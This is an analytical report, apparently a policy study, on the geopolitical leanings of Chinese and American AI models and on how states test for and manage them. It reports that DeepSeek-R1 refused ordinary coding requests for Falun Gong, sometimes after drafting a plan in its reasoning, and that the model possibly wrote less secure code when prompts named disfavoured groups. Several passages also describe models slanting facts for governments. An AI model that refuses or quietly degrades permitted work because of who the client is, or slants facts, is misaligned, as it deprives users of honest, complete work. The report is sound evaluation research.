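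The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt. One version said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a detail unrelated to the tasks. The model answered each combination five times, and a second language model rated the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person rated 85 answers as a check, and the second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

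When prompts included no political or other context, 19% of DeepSeek's answers contained security vulnerabilities. When prompts mentioned the Tibetan control system, 27.2% did, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

Each version of the prompt produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, and the answers are treated as independent, the difference of 8.2 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.8. A gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, three or four such gaps would appear on average even if politics made no difference. But CrowdStrike reports significant effects for several related subjects, including Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, and chance is a weaker explanation for a cluster like that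 than for one striking result.

CrowdStrike gives baseline figures for two Western models but, as the security outlet Lawfare pointed out, doesn't report how they perform under the same political prompts. Readers therefore can't tell whether the effect is specific to DeepSeek, since mentioning any unusual client might slightly worsen any model's code.

In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes trying several ways to reproduce the result, without success. The closest copy of the original experiment compared two of CrowdStrike's political triggers with a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference. Asking the judge simpler yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code was open to one particular kind of attack, didn't change that.

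The failure to replicate is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only 100 answers per condition, the test would usually miss an effect as large as CrowdStrike's rise from 19% to 27%, because the standard error would be about 6 points. The judge also rated 85% of the ordinary code vulnerable, compared with CrowdStrike's baseline of 19%. Either the tasks were harder or the judge was stricter, and such a high baseline left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the replicators had no background in security.

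The claim about insecure code is therefore unconfirmed. If the effect is real, it may be unintentional. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write bad code for particular groups, and instead suggests "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training has harmful side effects on unrelated tasks. Training that linked Uyghurs or Falun Gong with something negative might have made the model's work for them worse in general, but nobody has tested this on R1's training.

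CrowdStrike's evidence about refusals is much stronger. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases it wrote a detailed plan and pieces of code in its reasoning, then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike used no outside filter, so this behaviour must come from the weights. The model's leaning on political questions had carried over to ordinary programming, where the customer's identity alone was enough to trigger a refusal.

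## What follows for states that use foreign models

Few countries can build a leading AI model, so most governments, schools and companies rely on American or Chinese ones. How much the models' geopolitical leanings matter to them depends on which models they use, what they use them for and whether they could switch.

### Who uses whose models

South Korea has some of the most detailed figures. The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea counted 1,845 models that Korean accounts published between January and August 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models (Lee 2026, *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*). Of these, 49.3% were built on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on Korean ones. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen alone was the basis of 864 models.

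*韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模* (Li and Tang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper, reports a Korean think tank's finding that nearly half of new Korean AI models from January to August were based on Chinese models. These are published models, and many are probably experiments rather than services with customers. The article also reports that none of the 102 Korean companies in the think tank's survey said it was using Chinese AI services. Both figures could be right, since a developer can try out Qwen at a company that would never buy a service from Alibaba.

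Chatbot use follows a very different pattern. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share in late 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. People in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. South Koreans hardly used it, so their government would miss most of the country's reliance on Chinese models if it looked only at chatbots.

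Microsoft sells competing products, but its explanation that access matters as much as quality is plausible. DeepSeek is free and doesn't require a credit card, and American services face restrictions in several countries where it is popular. DeepSeek's chatbot is also often the default on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei (ClickOrlando, *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, 2026). Someone in Havana may not have a practical choice between a model with a Chinese leaning and one with an American leaning.

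Developers who pay for access to models also use Chinese ones heavily. *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), from Global Times, another state-run paper, reports usage on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models in one place. In one week of August 2026, its customers used 34.25 trillion tokens from Chinese models and 9.17 trillion from American ones. Many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so this ratio doesn't describe the whole market. The American total had more than doubled since the week before, so a single week is weak evidence of a trend.

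### Where a leaning could do harm

The risk is clearest in foreign-policy work. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised the Chinese Communist Party's work for "a community with a shared future for mankind". On questions about a country's Taiwan policy, CEIAS judged that the share of answers that failed ranged from 42% for GLM to 86% for Qwen. A diplomat who used such an answer in a briefing could attribute Beijing's position to another government.

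CEIAS asked each question once per language, through OpenRouter, and used Claude to score the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But Estonia's foreign intelligence service had already reported a similar problem in 2026, warning that DeepSeek conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda when discussing Estonia's security.

Translation and summaries carry a less obvious risk, because the wording of the source document can affect the model's output. The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5 with support from Japan's economy ministry. When Colville and colleagues asked it about the Senkaku Islands by their Japanese name, it acknowledged Japanese control. When they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it answered that the islands had been Chinese since ancient times. An analyst who asked such a model to summarise a Chinese document about the islands would be giving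 it the name that triggered this answer.

Public information services and schools reach people who may know little about the subject. Zetrix, which operates Malaysia's online government services, built NurAI, an assistant for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia, on DeepSeek's V3 model. Colville and colleagues asked it about an area that China, Malaysia and Indonesia all contest, and its answer about sovereignty changed with the language of the question, so two citizens of one country could get opposite answers from the same service.

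### The security argument and the reply

*Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that widespread use of Chinese models gives Beijing leverage over other countries. It also argues that these models carry security weaknesses and the Chinese Communist Party's ideology into foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Part of DeepSeek-R1's censorship remains in the downloaded version, which supports the point about ideology. But the report's claim that ideological alignment is deepening with every new model goes too far, since Ozerov found in October that GLM-5.3 Flash openly described human rights violations by China.

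Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including non-Chinese companies that had retrained Chinese models, and found none completely free of official Chinese framing. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded the report, but the authors alone are responsible for that conclusion. The study is qualitative, with about three attempts per question, so it shows that the framing can survive retraining but doesn't measure how often users would encounter it.

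The usual reply is that developers choose models for good practical reasons. Liu Shaoshan, who works at an AI institute in Shenzhen, told Li and Tang that Koreans choose Chinese models for their performance, cost and ease of use, and that countries get locked in by relying too much on any single supplier. Both Liu and the newspaper have an interest in this view, but the savings are real. The Korean think tank found that output from Chinese models cost about one thirty-fourth as much as output from comparable top models. The difference fell to about fourfold for a complete set of benchmark tasks, perhaps because the Chinese models wrote more to finish the same work. Even a fourfold difference could determine whether a school can afford an AI assistant.

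American models have leanings too. The ones Chupilkin tested favoured Ukraine in all 112 languages, and a government that disagrees with Washington about a war has reason to check how an American model describes that war. Chinese and American models still differ, because China requires companies to keep certain political content out of their models' answers, while no American law requires a model to support US foreign policy.

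How much a model's leaning matters also depends on who is using it. For Taiwan, the disputed question is whether the state exists. A country with no territorial dispute with China, few diplomats and a small budget may reasonably care more about price, but it could still lose access to the model. A Korean industry official told Lee that sanctions or sudden licence changes could disrupt companies that had built on one country's models. This risk applies to American models as well as Chinese ones.

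### Banning a model or restricting its use

Most bans so far cover the use of DeepSeek's service on government devices or by government staff. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) lists Australia, Taiwan, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands among the governments that adopted one in 2025. Some US Commerce Department bureaus also adopted bans, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. Tech.co's *Which Countries Have Banned DeepSeek Already?* reports that Taiwan's ban extends to state-owned businesses and public schools.

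These bans were mainly meant to protect data, because DeepSeek stores users' requests on computers in China, though Taiwan also mentioned censorship. Banning the app on official devices addresses the data problem fairly directly and has few drawbacks where staff can use another service. Keeping the public away from an app is harder because people can hide their location with a virtual private network, as GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* points out.

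App bans are of limited use against the geopolitical leanings of foreign models. South Korea suspended new downloads of the DeepSeek app from February to April 2025 over data protection. The suspension did not cover the weights of Chinese models, and the Chinese share of the base models used to build new Korean models more than doubled the next year. A ministry could ban DeepSeek and then unknowingly buy an assistant built on it, because many open-weight licences let a company rebrand a model without naming the original. Colville and colleagues want the European Union to require companies to disclose the underlying model. Disclosure would cost companies little, and buyers would know which leanings to test for.

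A government can also limit the tasks for which models are used. In February 2025 India's finance ministry asked its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek for official work. It treated the American and Chinese products alike because its concern was the confidentiality of documents. A rule meant to address geopolitical leanings would instead restrict use according to the subject of the task.

The CEIAS results suggest that this could work for many routine tasks, because questions about food, geography, education and most economic topics produced normal answers about nearly every country.

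Taiwan was the exception, with CEIAS finding significant censorship in 81% of all answers about it. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first asserted that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. A tourist office in Taipei could not use Qwen for restaurant descriptions, though one in Prague probably could. Sorting by subject also misses cases like DeepSeek-R1's refusals to write ordinary code for Falun Gong.

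### Running open weights at home

A state that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers keeps its data at home and can go on using that version even if the developer stops publishing new ones. The head of a Nigerian start-up that builds on DeepSeek told Bloomberg that such models are flexible, cheap and helpful for keeping data under local control. But the state has to pay for the servers and the staff to run them, and running the model locally does not remove the political leaning in its weights.

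A model's political leaning can be more visible in its downloadable version than on the developer's website. Colville and colleagues compared the downloadable version of Kimi-K2-Thinking, without internet access, with the version on the developer's international website. The downloadable version followed Beijing's line closely on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The website version gave balanced answers to some of the same questions and drew on sources such as Human Rights Watch, but it cut off other answers partway through.

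Colville and colleagues think web access probably explains the difference, but the website's version had also received additional training. Running the downloaded model with and without the same search tool would separate the two explanations. If search is the cause, a ministry could reduce the leaning fairly cheaply by connecting the model to sources it trusts. The ministry would be responsible for choosing those sources, and a poor choice could introduce another leaning.

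### Retraining a model to remove its leaning

Perplexity, an American search company, made the best-known attempt at this in 2025 with R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions censored in the original. Tests of such a model should check both whether it still refuses those questions and whether retraining has replaced the Chinese government's positions with the American government's.

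Several Japanese companies have retrained Qwen. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) put 300 questions in Chinese to four of these retrained models, 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama. The questions came from a Chinese test set on subversion, national security and separatism. The researchers counted answers containing phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "as an AI language model".

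| Models | Refused or hedged |
|---|---|
| Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Japanese model D | 35.7% |
| Japanese model C | 11.0% |
| Japanese models A and B | 0% |
| Llama models, average | 5.8% |

These refusal rates are imperfect evidence of a Chinese leaning. Many of the questions are requests for help with wrongdoing, such as using false information to build support for Uyghur independence, and a cautious model from any country might refuse them. One Llama model refused 21.3% of the time. The wording of the answers is stronger evidence. Model D called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive", and model C wrote that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China.

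Models A and B show that retraining can remove much of the leaning. A model that repeated official positions without apologising would also score 0%, but Ito and Takaguchi read the answers and confirmed that the political content had decreased. All four models had further training on Japanese text, so they could not explain why A and B changed much more than the other two.

The preference for China that Bladon and Bent measured in Qwen 2.5 appeared only after Alibaba's post-training. A company that does its own post-training on the base model might therefore inherit less of that preference than one that retrains the finished assistant. Japanese companies have started from both kinds of model, so researchers could test this by comparing the results.

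Even successful retraining can fail on unusual inputs. NurAI gave Colville and colleagues a balanced answer about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When they misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. They also cite studies in which censorship returned after someone compressed a retrained model to run on cheaper hardware. A buyer should test the exact version it will use, including with misspelled questions and in every language its staff speak.

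The expense discourages thorough retraining. Colville and colleagues propose that the EU use its publicly funded computing centres to retrain Chinese models and find out which methods work best. That would be cheaper than every ministry attempting it separately.

### A version of ChatGPT for one country

A government can instead ask a foreign company to adapt its model. OpenAI's policy *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) describes this as a way for countries that can't build leading models to get systems suited to their language, laws and culture. The company was already testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that used the local curriculum.

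Some limits apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI will not let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance, or be used to manipulate people or weaken their participation in civic life. It makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may change their language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires the model to leave something out, the answer must state what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added.

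Such a notice would be better than silent omission, because the user would know to look elsewhere. But a notice can't restore the balance if a law removes most of one side's case. Suppose a country banned criticism of its conduct in a war. ChatGPT's answers could include a notice that the criticism had been left out, but users would still read only the defence. OpenAI doesn't explain how it would reconcile such a law with its promise about balance.

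On the day OpenAI published the policy, Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42 is an AI company whose chairman is the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser. The plan was to adapt ChatGPT to the local dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

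That hope comes from a single source, and the details were still under discussion. Fulfilling it would clearly conflict with OpenAI's promise about facts and balance if that promise applied. But OpenAI makes the promise for its own consumer products, and a version for government staff may not count as a consumer product. The red lines for all deployments don't mention balance between political views.

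OpenAI planned to adapt its model for the UAE through post-training instead of training a new one. Post-training is much cheaper and, as with Qwen, could still change the model's judgements about countries a great deal. To find out how the UAE's version differed from the global one, a tester would need to ask both the same questions in Arabic and English.

The global ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with restrictions where local law required them. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 70.1% of the country's working-age people used AI in early 2026, the highest share in the world. Restrictions on the global ChatGPT could therefore affect far more people than the government's own chatbot would. Localisation also wouldn't reduce the UAE's dependence on OpenAI, because the company would still control the underlying model.

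### Building a national model

Singapore has spent more than most small countries on independence from foreign models. Its programme for two national language models, SEA-LION and MERaLiON, has a budget of S$70 million. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a Singaporean minister, acknowledged that SEA-LION is not a frontier model. It is meant to understand the region's languages and circumstances.

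Even this model is built on a foreign one. In November 2025 a new version switched from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the collaboration added 100 billion in Southeast Asian languages, less than 0.3% as much. A later version also builds on Qwen, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. Training on local text can improve a model's Malay or Thai without replacing what the original learned about China. When Colville and colleagues tested a government-backed Singaporean model built on Qwen3, it reproduced Chinese propaganda in some languages but not in others.

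A model's stated nationality can also mislead buyers. Ito and Takaguchi found that some Qwen-based models had been entered as "domestic base models" in a Japanese government programme. A ministry that chose one of these models to avoid foreign influence could still be exposed to it.

Kamińska and Klynina tested Gemma 3 and its Ukrainian and Russian versions on ten wartime narratives, and found that the country a model is meant to serve is also a poor guide to its answers. These are the average shares of probability that each model gave to the well-documented account, rather than the Kremlin's, when asked in Russian for a structured analysis.

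| Model | Share for the documented account |
|---|---|
| Saiga (Russian) | 78.0% |
| MamayLM (Ukrainian, made in Bulgaria) | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 (the original) | 70.0% |
| Lapa (Ukrainian) | 50.5% |

The two Ukrainian models differ by 27 points, although they share a foundation and an intended audience. Lapa gave the Kremlin's account the larger share on six of the ten narratives. The widest gap was on whether Ukraine has a Nazi regime that needs "denazification", where Lapa gave the documented account 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. Both models listed much the same facts, but Saiga called the Kremlin's arguments propaganda, while Lapa presented them as a respectable position in a historical debate.

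Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's additional training included little political history and little Russian. Lapa was also about 12 points below the four-model average in Ukrainian and 9.5 points below it in English, so weak Russian can't be the whole explanation. The models agreed much more about well-documented events. In Russian, all four gave 75% to the documented account of Crimea's annexation, and Lapa never gave less than 60% to the documented account of the killings in Bucha.

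The answer format also affected the results. On whether Ukrainians and Russians are separate peoples, Gemma gave the documented account 35% in the structured analysis and 75% in a short conversational answer. In the structured analysis, it wrote that the evidence for separate peoples was stronger, then assigned the higher probability to the opposing account. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Lapa would spread propaganda in ordinary use, but it does show that a Ukrainian agency should test a Ukrainian model in Russian before relying on it.

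A national model can also protect the government that sponsors it. Colville and colleagues tested a model that a university in the UAE had built on Qwen2.5. Its English answers gave the facts about alleged Emirati abuses in prisons in Yemen, but its Arabic answers described the same information as unreliable and stressed the government's denial. They also found that Indian companies' models built on DeepSeek refused questions about Narendra Modi's democratic record. The refusals may reflect the companies' caution rather than an official order, but an Indian user would miss the information either way. Russia's planned test of "traditional values" would make this kind of protection a condition of state support.

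### Using several models side by side

A state doesn't have to rely on one supplier. SEA-LION now has versions built on four different open models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. If Alibaba changed Qwen's licence, Singapore could continue with another version. Li and Tang's article recommends that Korean companies stay compatible with several models for the same reason, to protect against losing access. Using several models doesn't correct a geopolitical leaning unless somebody compares their answers.

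Such a comparison works less well if the models make the same mistakes. If two models each leave an important fact out of 20% of their summaries, and their omissions are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time, and an analyst who reads both summaries will usually notice the omission. If the models fail on the same subjects, both could miss it 20% of the time, and their agreement would give the analyst false confidence.

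Models from different countries share some sources of error. State media text appears in the training data of American as well as Chinese models, and some companies train their models on the output of other companies' models. All nine models that Alali and colleagues tested favoured Greece over Türkiye on the Aegean islands, so a Turkish diplomat who consulted all nine would have found no disagreement to investigate.

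Comparing models also takes money and staff time. A foreign ministry could spend less by using one cheap model for routine work and sending only questions on disputed subjects to two or three models developed in different countries. Someone who knows the subject would still have to read the answers and check the original sources, because the answer most models give can be wrong.

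## Who tests models for national leanings, and against what standard

The best-documented government test for geopolitical leanings checks only for China's positions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, runs the test. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directs CAISI to study leading Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results "as appropriate".

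### Counting Beijing's talking points

American officials had begun such tests before the plan came out. Reuters' *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* describes a joint effort by the State and Commerce Departments to put fixed lists of questions, in Chinese and English, to models including Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Officials scored whether a model engaged with each question and, if it did, how closely its answer matched Beijing's talking points. The Chinese models' answers matched those talking points significantly more often than American models' answers did, for example by backing China's claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea. One State Department official said the government might publish the results to warn about slanted tools from a rival.

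NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The rates behind that ratio were low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for V3.1, against 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines, so filters on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the difference.

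The test had 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. If each model answered every question once in each language, the gap of about 2.5 percentage points in English has a standard error of up to 1.9 points and could be chance. The gap of about 9.5 points in Chinese has a standard error of up to 2.6 points and is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence that V3.1 leans towards Beijing is therefore strong in Chinese and weak in English.

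A US House committee had published a far higher figure in April 2025. It found that DeepSeek alters or suppresses up to 85% of its responses to suit the party (Taipei Times, 2025). That can't be true of everything people ask a chatbot, so the figure presumably refers to politically sensitive questions. It also includes suppressed answers, while CAISI counted the narratives that a model repeated.

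CAISI tested another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. This time it reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. If a question has eight talking points and the answer agrees with two, that answer scores 25%. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic, so an English-only test would have missed most of its leaning.

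A score of 26% could mean that every answer agreed with about a quarter of the talking points, or that about a quarter of the answers agreed with all of them, so it doesn't show what share of the answers were propaganda. These scores also can't be compared with the DeepSeek figures from September, because CAISI had since added questions and talking points.

Kimi's Chinese score was about the same as that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The memo Reuters saw described more signs of censorship in each new version of the Chinese models. But CAISI ranked DeepSeek's V3.1 as less censored than the older R1-0528, so the trend did not hold for every release.

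The method has two weaknesses. The first is that a model that refuses a question agrees with no talking points, so refusing more often could lower its score unless CAISI scores refusals some other way. The State and Commerce test avoided this by scoring engagement separately. The second is that a talking point can be true. Beijing often points out that most states don't recognise Taiwan as a country, and a model that mentions this is accurate. If the list contains statements like that, even a perfectly accurate model would score above zero.

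CAISI applies the test to American models, but only to see whether they repeat China's positions. It has published no matching score for the US government's positions. GPT-5's low score could therefore mean that the model describes disputes evenly or that it describes them as the US government does. Scoring every model against both governments' positions would help distinguish these possibilities.

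### No political scores in two 2026 reports

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics and cost, but included no political test (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, didn't include one either. Its section on which requests the model refuses used requests about hacking and biology.

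CAISI may still run the political test without publishing it, but its published scores don't show whether V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 leans less towards Beijing than the 2025 models did. That would be useful to know, since Ozerov's audit found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse political questions but often endorse official positions.

The government has also renamed the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes an agency with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the government had asked the agency's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed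 a similar account that three senior officials would move there.

The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August, and newer guidance on testing methods. The change in who the centre reports to may matter more for testing geopolitical leanings, because staff who answer to the White House could easily publish a critical score for a Chinese model but would find it much harder to report that an American model repeats the White House's position on a war.

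American models must meet the neutrality condition for federal purchases, which the action plan also called for. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* treats the examination of Chinese models as a related effort, although the condition mainly concerns domestic politics and the CAISI test concerns a foreign government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* warns that requiring developers to prove their objectivity to win contracts could politicise procurement. CAISI has also agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI before buying it. These evaluations would be a natural place to test American models on foreign disputes, but nothing in the agreement's published summary suggests that CAISI plans to do so.

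### What other official bodies test

Other governments' AI institutes have mostly tested Chinese models for their ability to attack computer systems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). On 41 tasks about exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. UK AISI did similar work alone for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Japan's AI safety institute tested GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

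Cyberattacks can do immediate damage, which is reason enough to test models for hacking ability. That ability is also much easier to score than national leanings. Governments running the same test would agree on whether an exploit works, but British and Chinese officials could disagree about whether an answer about Taiwan passes.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). China, Russia, Ukraine and Taiwan are not members.

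The network ran joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, none of which appears to have covered territorial disputes or wars. The second comes closest in method. It tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages and was led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same institutes could also have asked models, in each language, who controls the Spratly Islands. The third tested agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office helped run the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

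The EU also funded Policy Genome's audit of what chatbots write about the war in Ukraine. Some member states have looked into the subject too. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, describes an Estonian report that found DeepSeek's answers about the war noticeably skewed. DeepSeek's answer to a question about the killings in Bucha vaguely acknowledged international concern and added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

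The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. The panel's job is to assess existing research, so it could summarise studies of geopolitical leanings, but somebody else would have to test the models.

Chinese tests score answers the opposite way from CAISI's. China's national standard penalizes answers that harm national unity, and some academic-style tests also reward knowledge of official doctrine. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) examined C-Eval, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in Chinese, and found a section on "Ideological and Moral Cultivation", a compulsory university subject that covers patriotism and citizens' role in a socialist state. A model can choose the answer a Chinese examiner expects without giving that answer to users, so a high score on that section is weak evidence of a leaning. But a developer who trains a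 model to do well on C-Eval has a reason to include text that teaches the party's view.

Saying that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China would therefore raise a model's score for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party on the US government's test and help it pass the Chinese government's. Each test can accurately measure how well answers match its government's answer key, but neither shows whether those answers are neutral.

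### Five standards for a neutral answer

A tester could judge answers by established fact, by UN resolutions and court rulings, by whether a model treats countries equally when their names are swapped, by whether it presents each side fairly, or by the foreign policy of the tester's own country. This table applies the five standards to Taiwan and Crimea, using US policy as the example for the last.

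| Standard | Taiwan | Crimea |
|---|---|---|
| Established fact | An elected government in Taipei governs the island, and Beijing claims it | Russia has controlled it since 2014, and Ukraine claims it |
| UN resolutions and court rulings | No resolution or ruling that both sides accept as settling title | A General Assembly resolution supports Ukraine |
| Swapped names | Needs an invented island | Needs an invented peninsula |
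| Fair statement of each side | More than two positions | Two main positions with very unequal support |
| US foreign policy | No position on who has sovereignty | Refused to recognise the annexation in 2014 |

Facts can establish who controls a territory and who claims it, but not who holds legal title. A model can also favor one side by leaving facts out, so an answer key based on facts has to list the ones a complete answer needs. Governments could disagree about that list, though the argument would probably be shorter than one over sovereignty.

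International law is much clearer on Crimea than on Taiwan. In March 2014 the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, and called on states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. Such resolutions don't normally bind states, and Russia can veto a binding one in the Security Council. Courts have avoided deciding who has title to the peninsula, including the European Court of Human Rights when it ruled in 2024 that Russia had systematically violated human rights there.

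A tester who marked answers about Taiwan "according to the UN" would first have to take a side in a dispute over General Assembly Resolution 2758. The 1971 resolution recognised the Beijing government's representatives as the only legitimate representatives of China at the UN, but it doesn't mention Taiwan. China argues that the resolution settled the island's status, while the United States argues that it settled only who holds China's seat.

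Swapping country names in a scenario tests whether a model applies the same rule to every country. *Poli-Bias* did this with invented crimes. The method can't be applied directly to two real places with different histories, but a tester could invent a peninsula that one country occupies and annexes after a referendum, then swap the occupying country. A model that condemned the annexation only when Russia carried it out would fail. A model that approved of every annexation would pass, because the test checks whether the model's standard is consistent, not whether it is a good one.

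Stating each side fairly works reasonably well as a standard for Taiwan if the answer covers more than Beijing's and Taipei's official positions, because people in Taiwan disagree about independence and many governments deliberately leave the island's status open. For Crimea, two accounts of equal length could suggest that the world is evenly divided. Adding the UN General Assembly's vote of 100 to 11 in favor of Ukraine's territorial integrity corrects this without telling the reader which side to take. The standard fails when one side's account is false, as with Russia's claim that Ukraine staged the killings in Bucha.

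Foreign policy is the least suitable answer key for testing neutrality, because it can change while the model stays the same. In 2025 news outlets reported American peace proposals that would have recognised Russian control of Crimea. If Washington had adopted one and updated its answer key, a model that kept calling Crimea Ukrainian would have been marked wrong for an answer previously marked right. Allies' answer keys also differ. A model that recited the American position on Taiwan would probably fail Ko's ten-question test, which requires answers to acknowledge the island's sovereignty.

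None of these standards works for every question. Established fact suits questions about who controls or claims a territory, and legal rulings suit the few questions about title that a court or a large UN majority has addressed. For the rest, a test can report each model's answers without marking them right or wrong.

### Tests for ministries and alliances

A foreign or defence ministry may have good reason to use its own policy as the standard, since a model that keeps arguing for a rival's position won't help its staff. In CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy*, Jensen and Atalan point out that the action plan calls for AI testbeds in fields such as healthcare and farming but not in foreign policy. They want NIST to work with the State Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on tests covering subjects such as negotiations over Ukraine and competition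 in the Taiwan Strait. Universities and think tanks would take part so that no single institution's view dominates.

CSIS has an interest in the idea because it built such a benchmark itself, but the proposal is sensible for a government that already uses models for this work. One of the proposal's aims is to find tendencies that "complicate the advancement of U.S. interests". A good result would therefore show that a model is suitable for American officials, but an Indonesian official could not infer from it that the model is neutral.

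Jensen and Atalan also propose shared benchmarks within alliances such as NATO, partly so that allies' systems can work together. Allies would agree on Crimea more easily than the UN's whole membership would, but Greece and Türkiye, both NATO members, disagree over the Aegean islands. All nine models that Alali and colleagues tested favoured Greece in that dispute, and Türkiye would be unlikely to accept an answer key that marked those answers correct.

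### The case for an international test

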